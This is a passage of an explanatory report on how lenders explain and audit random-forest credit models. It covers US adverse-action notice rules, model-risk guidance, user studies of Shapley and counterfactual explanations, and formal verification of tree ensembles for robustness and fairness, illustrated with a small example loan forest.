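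However, the notice can be very short. The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to be factors that the lender actually considered or scored, but the lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, the lender can write "length of residence" without saying that it was too short. The commentary also advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help. Sufficient reasons can be too long for such a notice, since they averaged about 18 features for the forests trained on spam data.

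The applicant with an income of 38 and a debt of 15 might therefore receive this:

> We refused your application. Principal reason: income.

The way a lender selects its reasons can leave out debt. One method in the commentary compares the applicant's score on each factor with the average among people who only just passed. The loan forest is equivalent to a points table in which this applicant gets one point for income and one for debt, and needs three in total. Three cells of the table give exactly three points. If they are equally common, people who just pass average two points for income and one for debt. The applicant is one point below that average on income and equal to it on debt, so this method gives only "income" as a reason. Comparing the applicant with all applicants gives the same answer if all 12 cells are equally likely.

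Yet paying off 5,000 of debt would have got the applicant the loan. They can't tell this from the notice, and may spend a year trying to get a raise.

A forest usually has no separate score for each factor, so a lender needs another way to select the reasons in a notice, and the method can change which reasons applicants see. Shapley attributions for the number of votes are −0.5 for income and 0 for debt, so the notice would again mention only income. Attributions for the decision itself are −1/3 for income and −1/6 for debt, so debt would appear as a second reason. A lender that lists every feature whose change alone could have led to approval would also name both. The commentary accepts various methods of selecting principal reasons but prohibits leaving one out, and it is not obvious whether debt counts as one here. The method based on possible changes seems the most useful for an applicant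 who wants to reapply.

The CFPB had addressed complex models directly in two circulars. In the first, as Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Circular 2022-03* describes, it explained that lenders must give specific reasons even if their algorithm is too opaque for them to identify those reasons accurately. In the second, published in the Federal Register in 2024, it said that lenders may not pick reasons from a sample checklist when none of them fits. The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. The regulation and its commentary remain, so a lender still can't use the opacity of its forest as an excuse, but there is no longer a CFPB circular in force that states this directly.

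From 1 January 2027, Colorado's amended AI law will require banks to show refused customers all the data that AI used to refuse them and give them a way to correct errors, as Crosman (2026) reports in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*. For the loan forest, the disclosure would be one line, "income 38,000, debt 15,000", and the applicant would spot a typing error at once. But a bank whose forest uses 200 features could send a list of 200 values, and the customer would still need the notice of reasons to see which of them mattered.

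### Lawful for one applicant, unlawful for a group

A regulator cannot tell from these notices whether the model refuses one group more often than another. Suppose the income limit of 30 leads the loan forest to refuse far more women than men. Each woman refused for earning less than that receives an accurate notice giving income as the reason. The difference appears only when someone compares the refusals of women and men.

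Until recently, American lenders could be liable under Regulation B for such a pattern, even an unintended one, unless they had a legitimate business justification. The CFPB has removed this "effects test", also called disparate impact, effective 21 July 2026, as Cooley explains in *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. Lenders must still state reasons for single decisions, but federal credit rules have dropped a test that required lenders and officials to look at the model as a whole.

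That may not last, because two organizations sued on 29 October 2026 to reverse the changes. Rouzer (2026) reports the suit in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, a press release from one of the groups representing the plaintiffs. American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* notes that states such as California, Massachusetts and New Jersey still have their own strict rules against discrimination.

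Intentional discrimination also remains illegal, and it can be hard to detect in a forest that never splits on race or sex. The Federal Reserve warned in November 2026 that records of rent and employment can act as proxies in lending decisions, as PYMNTS reports in *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026). A reason such as "rental history" on a notice is specific and may be accurate, but it doesn't show whether rental history is acting as a proxy.

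### What bank supervisors want to see

Supervisors also care about these models because a bad one can lose a bank money. The main American guidance was SR 11-7, issued in 2011, until three agencies replaced it on 17 April 2026 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). They also withdrew 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models, according to the law firm Orrick's summary, *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

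The new guidance covers machine learning models, including a lender's forest, but excludes generative AI and AI agents. It is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It is not enforceable, and supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act if poor management of a model leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

The guidance covers the model as a whole. Before a bank relies on a forest, people with enough expertise and independence should examine its design, data and tests. The bank should then compare predictions with outcomes and keep monitoring the model as conditions change. If assessing a model's theory is impractical, the guidance suggests "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models". It doesn't specify which measures, so a bank could use anything from a ranking of features to a merged tree. The same principles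 apply to a forest bought from a vendor, though the bank may not receive its code.

In November 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, introduced *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework to help its examiners assess AI. The title is the current administration's term for AI in general. The framework covers credit decisions but creates no new expectations for banks, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). Banks may classify a use of AI by its possible consequences and the degree of human oversight, rather than by how sophisticated the technology is, so a small forest that decides mortgages could deserve more attention than a huge one that sorts mail.

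For the loan forest, a validation report along these lines might read:

> The model decides personal loan applications. On applications from a later year than the training data, it predicted default nearly as well as a larger forest. Its income limits are fixed, so if wages rise by 10%, it will approve more people who are no more likely to repay than before. The limits need a yearly review.

Such a report helps the bank find faults, and for a forest this small it could include the complete policy. It omits the reasons for individual refusals and contains little about people the forest should have approved. The guidance defines model risk in terms of financial consequences. Comparing predictions with outcomes doesn't identify wrongly refused applicants either, because the bank can see which borrowers defaulted but never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

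## Do local explanations help the people who receive them?

The law can require a lender to explain a refusal, but the applicant may not understand the explanation, and a loan officer may not make better decisions because of it. Researchers have tested both understanding and decision quality in experiments, some of which used tree ensembles.

### Guessing the whole from single cases

Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, asked people with little knowledge of AI to act as private lenders on a crowd-lending website. A random forest of 100 trees predicted each borrower's risk of default. Participants saw a table of 16 loan requests, in which red or blue shading showed each fact's Shapley attribution, meaning how much it raised or lowered the predicted risk from the average of 32%. For one borrower, having three or more dependents lowered the predicted risk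 by 7 percentage points. Participants could also ask to see other loan requests, or invent a borrower and see the prediction.

Forty people took part with a moderator and 107 took part online by themselves. They rated their understanding of the model from 1 to 7 at several stages.

| Stage | Moderated group | Online group |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions only | Not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
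| After writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After a test of eight questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

After seeing their results, 63% of the moderated group and 72% of the online group gave a lower rating than they had after exploring the explanations. The online group ended up less confident than it had been before seeing any explanations.

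Participants did poorly on the test. In six questions they predicted a new borrower's risk by choosing from five ranges, and in two they picked which of three borrowers had the highest or lowest risk. The moderated group averaged 2.85 correct answers out of eight and the online group 2.66, while guessing would give 1.86. The forest was also easy to learn, since its seven features had only two to four possible values each, which allowed just 384 combinations.

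Every participant saw explanations before taking the test, so the experiment can't show whether explanations improved their answers. Participants did overestimate how much they had learned from the explanations.

Six participants thought aloud as they worked. One decided that credit history affected the risk in the same way regardless of the other features, then found an exception. Some assumed that increasing a feature's value always moved the risk in the same direction, and called the model illogical when it didn't.

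Readers would have similar trouble with the loan forest. In the attributions for the number of votes, a debt of 15 gets −0.17 at an income of 25, 0 at incomes of 35 and 45, and +0.17 at an income of 60. Each number is correct, but readers would struggle to work out the four-line loan policy from them.

*Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (2023) reports that people understood Shapley explanations significantly less well for cases close to the decision boundary. An explanation is most useful to an applicant in these cases, because a small change could have reversed the decision.

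### Showing people the whole model

An alternative to local explanations is to show people a simple model in full. *It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022) compared this with a random forest in two studies of 168 people each. Participants in the first study worked in education and saw models that predicted which students would fail, while those in the second worked in property and saw models that predicted which houses would sell for at least $645,000.

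Each participant saw two of four models: a decision tree with its diagram, a linear model with its formula, a forest alone, and a forest with Shapley attributions for the specific case. Everyone also saw how important each feature was to the model overall.

The first task was to predict the model's answer for a new student or house. Overall, people did about as well with the forests as with the readable models. Attributions seemed to help in the housing study, where people did best with the forest that included attributions, but in the education study people did best with the forest alone. The best forest was not significantly better than the decision tree in either study.

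The second task was to name the feature that mattered most to the model overall.

| Model shown | Correct, education | Correct, housing |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 65 of 83 | 20 of 76 |
| Linear model | 72 of 77 | 71 of 84 |
| Forest alone | 60 of 69 | 45 of 72 |
| Forest with attributions | 87 of 91 | 75 of 88 |

The decision tree did worst in both studies. Many people picked the feature at the top of the diagram or one near the bottom, although the instructions stated how important each feature was. So even a small tree can mislead people who don't know how to read it.

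The attributions had an advantage in this task because the feature with the largest attribution was almost always the most important one overall. Naming that feature also requires much less understanding than explaining how features interact. Bell and colleagues conclude that people can understand what a model does without knowing how it works, but their experiments tested people's understanding of only a small part of what it does.

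In preliminary results from *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* (2021), people who saw a global explanation, a transparent account of the whole mechanism, generalized to other cases much better than people who saw explanations of single predictions. People who saw Shapley explanations overestimated how well they could generalize, as in the lending experiment.

### Which explanations reveal unfairness

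Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Models*, asked 160 online workers to judge whether predictions about criminal defendants were fair. The model was a logistic regression, not a forest, and predicted whether each defendant would reoffend. Each worker saw one of four kinds of explanation:

- global: how strongly each feature counted for or against defendants
- global: how often past defendants in each category had reoffended
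- local: which changes to this defendant's features would reverse the prediction
- local: how many past defendants with the same features had the predicted outcome

Each worker rated six predictions. Changing the defendant's race would have reversed two of them. Workers rated these two as less fair than the others, and the gap was larger with local explanations. The clearest difference was between the explanation that listed changes and the one that showed how strongly each feature counted (p = 0.02). Two other comparisons also found a larger gap with local explanations than with global ones, but the differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.07).

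A local explanation such as "if he had been white, the prediction would have been different" shows the reader what is wrong with a particular prediction. A global explanation shows that the model uses race, but the reader still has to work out whether race decided that prediction.

The workers' own views also affected their ratings. A third of them considered it fair or neutral to use race, and learning that race had determined a prediction didn't lower this group's ratings as it did those of other workers. Workers who already trusted machine learning found predictions even fairer after reading a global explanation. People can therefore learn the same fact about a model from an explanation and still disagree about whether the model is fair.

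Dodge and colleagues also chose the cases so that race decided a third of them. Race decided about 2% of the cases in their test data, so someone reading explanations of ordinary cases would rarely see the problem.

### Better decisions or just more confidence

The study closest to a loan officer's daily work comes from fraud detection. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026), 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, reviewed cases and decided whether each was risky. The models were boosted trees and logistic regressions. Reviewers always saw the model's score. For some cases, they also saw a chart of Shapley attributions, calculated in one of eight ways, with written reasons based on them.

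Across 3,735 reviews, none of the eight versions made people more accurate, but explanations consistently made them more confident. This could worsen automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's answer without checking it. The usual technical measures of a good explanation, such as concentrating credit on a few features, didn't predict which explanations people would find clear.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports another experiment, in which people made predictions from tabular census or student data with an AI's help. They followed the AI more often when its prediction came with a neutral or mildly persuasive written explanation than when they saw the prediction alone, but their accuracy did not change significantly.

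*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of a prediction separately from the effect of its explanation, using visual puzzles and neural networks rather than tabular data and tree ensembles. Working alone, 27 people got 37.0% of the puzzles right. Their accuracy rose to 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer and was 48.8% after they also saw an explanation. Their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation, from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5.

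But explanations sometimes improve decisions. The same researchers gave 80 people logic questions from the US law school admission test. Those who saw a language model's explanation along with its answer got 72.5% right, while those who saw only the answer got 48.5%. The model was right 60% of the time, so people must have corrected some of its mistakes. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), explanations made people better at inspecting images of products, without slowing them down.

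The results may be mixed partly because explanations help only if they tell people something they don't already know. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) supports this with a reanalysis of two earlier experiments. Explanations improved people's ability to spot deceptive texts, where they added useful information, but barely helped people judge whether a text was positive or negative, where they added little. The explanation of a logic question also contains an argument that the reader can check.

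An attribution such as "income −0.5" is usually of limited use to a loan officer. The officer can already see the applicant's income, and the attribution describes how income affected the forest's prediction, not whether the applicant will repay. It is more useful when the officer knows something missing from the forest's inputs, such as that the recorded income is out of date.

### Different methods, different answers

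An applicant usually gets one explanation, so they can't tell whether another method would have given different reasons. People who use several methods often find that the reasons differ.

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They mostly meant that the methods chose different top features, ranked them differently, or differed on whether a feature had raised or lowered the prediction. One recalled a loan refusal in which one method showed a bankruptcy counting toward the refusal and another showed it counting against.

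Krishna and colleagues then compared explanation methods on several models, including random forests and boosted ensembles of 50 trees. For the tree ensembles, they compared KernelSHAP, which can estimate Shapley attributions for any model, with LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the predictions around one case. The two methods disagreed about as much on random forests as on boosted trees. Across the models, methods tended to disagree more on credit data with 20 features than on criminal justice data with seven.

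In the study, 25 people compared pairs of explanations and said in 68% of their answers that the two mostly or completely disagreed. The explanations were for a neural network, and the researchers had picked the cases, so 68% is not the rate of disagreement for ordinary predictions.

Few participants had a good way to settle disagreements between explanations. Of the 14 who had encountered the problem in their work, seven relied on a personal rule, such as using their favorite method, five had no solution, and two suggested measuring how closely each explanation matched the model.

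A common reply is that the methods give different results because they explain different things about a prediction. The loan forest shows how this can happen for the applicant with an income of 45 and a debt of 15.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| How did each feature move the number of votes from the average? | Income +0.5, debt 0 |
| How did each feature move the decision from the average? | Income +1/3, debt +1/6 |
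| Which facts guarantee the loan? | Income above 40 and debt at most 20 |
| Which feature matters if income and debt change by at most 3? | Neither |

All four answers are correct. The first two differ because a vote can change without changing the majority. The last resembles LIME when it is restricted to very similar applicants. The eight versions in the fraud study all use the same Shapley formula and differ only in how they fill in the features treated as unknown.

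Two explanation methods can disagree without either being wrong because they answer different questions, but knowing this doesn't help an applicant who isn't told which question their explanation answers. Other disagreements come from error. LIME's linear model can fit the forest badly, for example, and Krishna and colleagues suspect that such errors grow as models become more complex.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more. That would spare data scientists some confusion, but two methods could agree that only income mattered for this applicant and both leave out the debt limit of 20.

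### Similar applicants, different reasons

Two nearly identical applicants can also receive different explanations from the same method. Suppose both have an income of 25, but one has a debt of 10 and the other a debt of 11. The loan forest refuses both. In the Shapley attributions for votes, debt contributes +0.71 for the first and −0.17 for the second. The lender could therefore write to the first applicant that debt helped the application and to the second that it hurt.

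This difference is real, because tree B approves anyone with a debt of at most 10. A forest's output jumps at its thresholds, so a faithful explanation sometimes has to jump too. An explanation that changed smoothly between these two applicants would hide the threshold.

Other differences come from random sampling. LIME and KernelSHAP usually rely on it, so two runs of the same method can give the same applicant different explanations. To limit this, Krishna and colleagues increased the number of samples until the results stopped changing much, which took 3,000 samples per case for LIME on tabular data. TreeSHAP doesn't have this problem because it calculates attributions without sampling.

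Oliveira e Silva and colleagues measured how much slight changes to a case altered its attributions. The versions that concentrated credit on a few features tended to be more sensitive to these changes than those that spread it more widely. A lender that wants short lists of reasons may therefore have to accept less stable ones. These measurements compare methods, but don't show how often similar applicants would receive different reasons in practice.

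### One decision or hundreds

For someone facing a single decision, the evidence favors counterfactual explanations, which state what would have changed the outcome. In *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI*, these explanations significantly improved people's ability to act on a decision, as did transparent explanations of the whole mechanism. Shapley explanations only made people think they could act. Counterfactual explanations also made people worse at generalizing to other cases, but that matters little to someone applying for a single loan.

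Shapley charts may be enough for someone who only wants to contest a decision. *The explanation dialogues* (2025) studied what experts expect from explanations under the GDPR. Participants found the charts confusing and only partly useful, but some thought a customer could use one to see what to ask about, and could contest the decision without fully understanding the explanation.

A loan officer who uses the forest every day needs to know when it is likely to be wrong, and reading more explanations of single cases does not reliably teach this. Practice with feedback looks more promising. In the lending experiment, 85% of the moderated group and 69% of the online group agreed that the procedure had helped them assess their understanding. *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* found that people predicted a model better after seeing explanations of cases it had got wrong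 and of changes that would reverse its answer. A lender could train its officers by having them guess the forest's decisions on past applications, including some it got wrong, before showing them what it decided.

It may also help to give the officer fewer cases to judge. In a second experiment with visual puzzles, Cohen and colleagues showed one group the probability the AI gave to each possible answer, and this group got 60.5% right. The researchers calculated afterward that the score would have been 69.5% if the AI had decided the puzzles where it clearly favored one option and people had decided the rest. That calculation used only 20 people's answers, so a lender would need to test such a rule on its own loans before letting the forest decide the clear cases alone.

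## Can an auditor judge a whole forest from local explanations?

Some faults never show up in ordinary applications. For example, the loan forest approves anyone with an income above 50, however much they owe, so someone who earns 55 and owes 900 gets the loan (all amounts in thousands). Anyone who read the four-line policy would notice this, but an auditor who has to judge a large forest from individual decisions may never come across such an applicant.

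### How many cases it takes

Suppose 1 applicant in 1,000 has an income above 50 and debts this large. The chance that a random sample misses all of them is 90% with 100 cases, 37% with 1,000 and 5% with about 3,000. For a fault that affects a share *p* of applicants, the number of cases that gives a 95% chance of meeting it is

$$n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}\approx\frac{3}{p}.$$

An auditor needs far more cases to find a fault that affects only a rare group. If 5% of applicants are self-employed and a fault affects 1 in 1,000 of them, it affects 1 in 20,000 applicants overall. The auditor then needs about 60,000 random cases. Sampling only self-employed applicants brings the number back down to 3,000, but the auditor must already suspect that group.

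The auditor also has to recognize the fault, and one who spots it only half the time needs to read 6,000 explanations instead of 3,000. Reading 3,000 at two minutes each already takes 100 hours. If none of those 3,000 contains the fault, it probably affects fewer than 1 applicant in 1,000, which could still be almost 200 people a year for a lender with 200,000 annual applications.

A guaranteed explanation can help because it also applies to cases other than the one it explains. For the applicant with an income of 60 and a debt of 5, "income above 50" is a sufficient reason for the approval. A careful auditor would notice that this reason sets no limit on debt, and so would find the fault even though this applicant owes very little. But "income above 30 and debt at most 10" is also a sufficient reason for the same approval, and it does not reveal the fault.

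Six well-chosen reasons cover every possible applicant to the loan forest. In larger forests, each reason covers a smaller share of cases. The LionForests rules that Mollas and colleagues tested covered 1.26% of cases on average, so an auditor would need about 80 rules to cover every case, even if no two overlapped. The auditor would probably cover the unusual cases last.

### Checking whether the explanations are true

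An auditor may also doubt that the explanations are correct. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, worked out how many cases it takes to check them without access to the model. Their auditor could be a regulator, or a group of applicants who pool the letters they received. The auditor has a random sample of applicants, with the model's decision and the explanation for each, but can't invent new applicants to see what the model decides.

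In this set-up, an explanation has two parts: a region around the applicant and a simple rule that should match the model inside that region. For "income above 40: approve", the region is everyone with an income above 40, and the rule approves them all. The explanation's error is the share of people in the region for whom the rule and the model disagree. If the loan forest's 12 cells are equally likely, the error is one in six, because the forest refuses applicants in one of the six cells above 40. The auditor sets a limit on the error, then estimates how many applicants received an explanation whose error exceeds it.

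To test a local explanation, the auditor looks for other applicants in the region it covers. Half of all applicants have an income above 40, so a sample of 100 contains about 50 people against whom the auditor can check this explanation, and about eight of them were refused. If the region contained only one applicant in a million, the sample would probably include nobody else from that region, and the explanation could be wrong without anyone noticing.

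The number of cases therefore depends on λ, the share of the population in the smallest region that any explanation uses. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg proved that for every auditor, there is some model and some set of explanations for which the auditor's estimate is wrong at least a third of the time if the sample has no more than

$$\frac{c_0}{\varepsilon\,\lambda^{\,1-c_1\varepsilon}}$$

cases. Here ε is the margin of error the auditor allows, and $c_0$ and $c_1$ are constants. For small ε, this is roughly proportional to 1/λ. They also found a method that needs a number of cases roughly proportional to 1/λ. It splits the sample in two and uses one half to test the explanations given to the other.

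The proof uses explanations of the same form as a forest's rules, each a box with a single answer. The result is for the worst case, so some forests may be much easier to audit. But a forest with many small cells can easily produce small regions. Suppose an explanation limits each of ten features to a range that contains half of all applicants, and the features are independent. Only 1 applicant in 1,024 meets all ten limits, so an auditor needs about 10,000 cases to find ten of them. With 20 features, the auditor needs about ten million.

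Removing unnecessary conditions makes an explanation easier to audit as well as to read. The Anchors rules in Mollas and colleagues' comparison covered 14.8% of cases on average, so an auditor with a sample of 100 people could test a typical rule on about 15 of them. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg accept that Anchors explanations can be auditable for tables with few features. However, λ depends on the smallest region, and an unusual applicant may get an explanation that covers almost nobody else.

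This result doesn't cover Shapley attributions because they have no clear region or rule. That probably makes them harder to check from decisions alone. An attribution of "income +0.5, debt 0" for one applicant doesn't imply what was decided for others, so those decisions can't easily show that it's wrong.

Passing the test would not be enough to make explanations trustworthy, because an explanation whose region contains only the applicant is always correct but useless. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that groups of applicants can't guarantee that explanations are true in complex cases with many features, and that an outside auditor needs more access to the model.

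### When the bank and the applicant want different things

Explanations supplied by a model's owner can mislead the people who rely on them. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue that the risk depends on whether the owner and those people want the same thing. A company that builds a tool for detecting skin cancer wants the doctors who use it to understand its mistakes. But a bank that has refused a loan has reason to prefer an explanation the applicant can't contest.

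According to Bordt and colleagues, a complicated model has no single true reason for a decision, so the bank can choose among many plausible explanations. On credit data with 20 features, they found more than 100 counterfactual explanations for each person. On diabetes data, a linear model and a random forest agreed on 94% of predictions, but their Shapley explanations could differ even for a patient for whom both models made the same prediction. An outsider may be able to reject an explanation that has nothing to do with the model, but has no general way to decide which of the rest is most correct.

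They also argue that explanations are of no use to an examiner who can query the model. The examiner would have to query the model to check that the explanations match it, and could use those queries to look for discrimination directly.

The point about choice is weaker when the reasons are proven, because a bank that chooses between "income above 50" and "income above 30 and debt at most 10" is choosing between two true statements. But it can still hide the problem with large debts by always choosing the second. A regulator could limit this freedom by fixing the method in advance, even if the choice of method were somewhat arbitrary.

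The point about queries applies to examiners, but applicants usually can't query the model. A notice that a debt of 10 would have been enough gives an applicant a target and a claim to hold the bank to. Bordt and colleagues would answer that this helps only if the notice is true. The applicant can check by paying the debt down to 10 and applying again, but that is expensive, and the bank may have changed its model by then.

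For an examiner, testing the model directly seems better than reading the bank's explanations. The examiner can choose the cases, for instance by submitting the same application twice with only the gender changed, instead of waiting for a suitable pair to turn up. But the examiner learns nothing from queries about combinations that nobody submits. Bordt and colleagues acknowledge that more research is needed on what an examiner can establish this way. They also limit their criticism to adversarial settings, and expect much of it not to apply to models that people can read.

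### Proving a property without reading the forest

An auditor with a copy of the forest can use a program to prove that a statement holds for every possible applicant. Forest GUMP does this by searching a single diagram that merges the trees, but many forests are too large to merge. Other programs work on the trees without merging them.

*Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) turns the task into a search through a network. Each leaf of each tree is a point, and a line joins two leaves if some applicant could reach both. A clique is a set of points that are all joined to each other. Each leaf covers a box-shaped region of possible applicants, and if every two boxes in a set overlap, then all of them share a common part. So a clique with one leaf from each tree always corresponds to a possible applicant, and the program has to check whether the votes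 in any such clique contradict the statement.

To check the statement "nobody with an income above 50 gets refused", the program first removes the leaves that applicants with such an income cannot reach. Tree A can still approve or refuse, but trees B and C have only approving leaves left. Even if A refuses, the applicant has two votes for approval, so the statement is true. The program proves this by taking the worst remaining leaf of each tree, without looking for cliques.

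This shortcut can be too pessimistic. In the earlier example, the three trees approve people with a job who own a home, people with a job who don't, and everyone with a job. Either of the first two trees could refuse someone with a job, but they can't both refuse the same person, because one refuses only those without a home and the other only those with one. If the program merges these two trees before applying the shortcut, it finds that one or the other will approve each person with a job, which gives a majority together with the third tree.

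Chen and colleagues merge the trees this way in small groups, then merge the groups if there is time. Stopping early gives a correct but cautious answer. They used the method to measure robustness, meaning how far an input's features can all move before the prediction might change. The table compares their method with mixed-integer programming, which finds the exact distance.

| Data set | Boosted trees | Exact method, per input | Chen and colleagues, per input | Share of exact distance guaranteed |
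|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 20 | 0.06 seconds | 0.02 seconds | 86% |
| Webspam | 100 | 47 seconds | 0.4 seconds | 66% |
| HIGGS (physics) | 300 | 68 minutes | 1.3 seconds | 79% |
| Handwritten 2s and 6s | 1,000 | 23 seconds | 0.6 seconds | 81% |

For the HIGGS model, the exact distance averaged only 0.28% of each feature's range, so tiny changes to the features could reverse a typical prediction. Training the model to resist such changes tripled the average distance but lowered its accuracy from 76.0% to 70.9%.

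Each of these guarantees applies only around one input, so an auditor who checks 500 inputs still has the sampling problem. The method also accepts larger boxes, such as everyone with an income above 50. Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues have proposed an analysis that identifies, without starting from test cases, parts of the input space where an attacker's changes don't alter an ensemble's predictions.

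### Two applicants who differ only in gender

An auditor can test a forest for fairness by searching for two applicants who differ only in gender but get different decisions. A mixed-integer program can represent both applicants, with constraints that their other features match and their decisions differ. If a solver proves that the program has no solution, changing only an applicant's gender never changes the forest's decision.

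This is hard in the worst case even for a single feature. Ahmad, Tayal and colleagues (2025) proved it for trees with up to three levels in *Sensitivity Verification for Additive Decision Tree Ensembles*. Varshney, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Aware and Scalable Sensitivity Analysis for Decision Tree Ensembles*, extended the result to trees with a single split.

In a small example, three one-split trees add 3, 5 and 8 points for yes answers to three different questions. A fourth subtracts 11.5 points for men and 10.5 for women, and the model approves anyone with a total above zero. Gender decides the outcome only if the other points add up to exactly 11, which happens when an applicant earns the 3 and the 8 but not the 5. With many such trees, checking whether gender can ever decide the outcome means finding out whether any selection of the points adds up to a given total, a well-known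 NP-hard problem.

It is often feasible to check real ensembles. Varshney and colleagues' program can handle up to 800 trees with eight levels. However, its counterexamples may be unrealistic. In one pair of images from a handwritten-digit test, the model classified one as a 3 and the other as an 8, but both were meaningless blobs. The researchers therefore steer the search toward pairs that resemble the training data. This makes a counterexample more convincing, but if the program skips regions with little data, finding no counterexample no longer proves that the model is fair to unusual applicants.

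A single counterexample doesn't show how common the problem is. Zhao, Toda and Kitamura (2025) measure this in *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles*. Their program lists the boxes of inputs in which an ensemble gives a single answer and looks for pairs of boxes with opposite answers. For each pair, it finds the inputs whose decision would change if a protected feature changed, and it adds up the space these inputs occupy. It also keeps upper and lower limits on the total, so the auditor can stop early.

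They tested boosted ensembles of 50 trees with three levels on five data sets. The program found the exact answer in all 25 settings, in 131 seconds on average. In a credit model, changing gender could reverse the decision in 2.2% of the input space, and changing age could do so in 0.04%. In a model of census incomes, the program proved that neither changing gender nor changing race could reverse a prediction.

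Zhao and colleagues also gave four testing programs an hour each to find affected inputs without using the trees' structure. For age in the credit model, the programs found between 12 and 1,930. In a model of law students, one protected feature affected 0.09% of the input space, and two of the programs found no affected inputs. An auditor who relied on either one would have wrongly concluded that the feature made no difference.

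The number of boxes can grow exponentially with the size of the ensemble. Naik, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles*, therefore estimate the number of affected cells instead of listing them all. In their tests, the estimate was guaranteed, with 90% confidence, to be within 10% of the true number. Their program solved 1,552 of 3,194 problems on ensembles of 10 to 100 trees within 30 minutes each, compared with 721 for the next best. About half the problems went unsolved, and many forests in use have more than 100 trees.

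Naik and colleagues imagine a regulator that allows a credit model to be sensitive on at most 1% of the input space. With a 10% margin of error, an estimate of 0.9% or less would pass. But the regulator would also have to define what the percentage measures. In the loan forest, a change in debt can reverse the decision for anyone with an income between 30 and 50. This income range covers six of the 12 cells, or 50%. If possible incomes run from 0 to 200, it covers 10% of the input space. If most applicants have middling incomes, it could include 60% of applicants.

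Lenders could also train models that are easier to check. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (2024) describes "large-spread" ensembles, for which some robustness checks are fast as long as the numbers involved are small. The general problem is still NP-hard even for these ensembles.

### What the auditor still has to ask

A proof covers every possible applicant, including those no sample would include. The lender can also give the auditor the forest without publishing it. But as with Forest GUMP's searches, someone has to think of the question first. If the auditor asked whether the loan forest ever lends to people who owe more than ten times their income, a solver would quickly find the applicant who earns 55 and owes 900.

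A standard list of questions would make the audit depend less on the auditor's imagination. The list might ask whether a higher income can ever hurt an applicant, whether a higher debt can ever help, and whether gender can ever change the decision. The loan forest passes all three checks but still approves a loan to the person who owes 900.

The choice of property also determines which kinds of unfairness the auditor can find. Ahmad and colleagues note that comparing people who differ only in a protected feature tests only one of many competing definitions of fairness. A forest that never uses gender passes this test, but the auditor would still have to compare refusal rates to see whether it refuses far more women than men.

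A proof also applies only to the version of the forest that the auditor received. It doesn't cover typing errors in the applications, and the auditor has to repeat it whenever the lender retrains the model.
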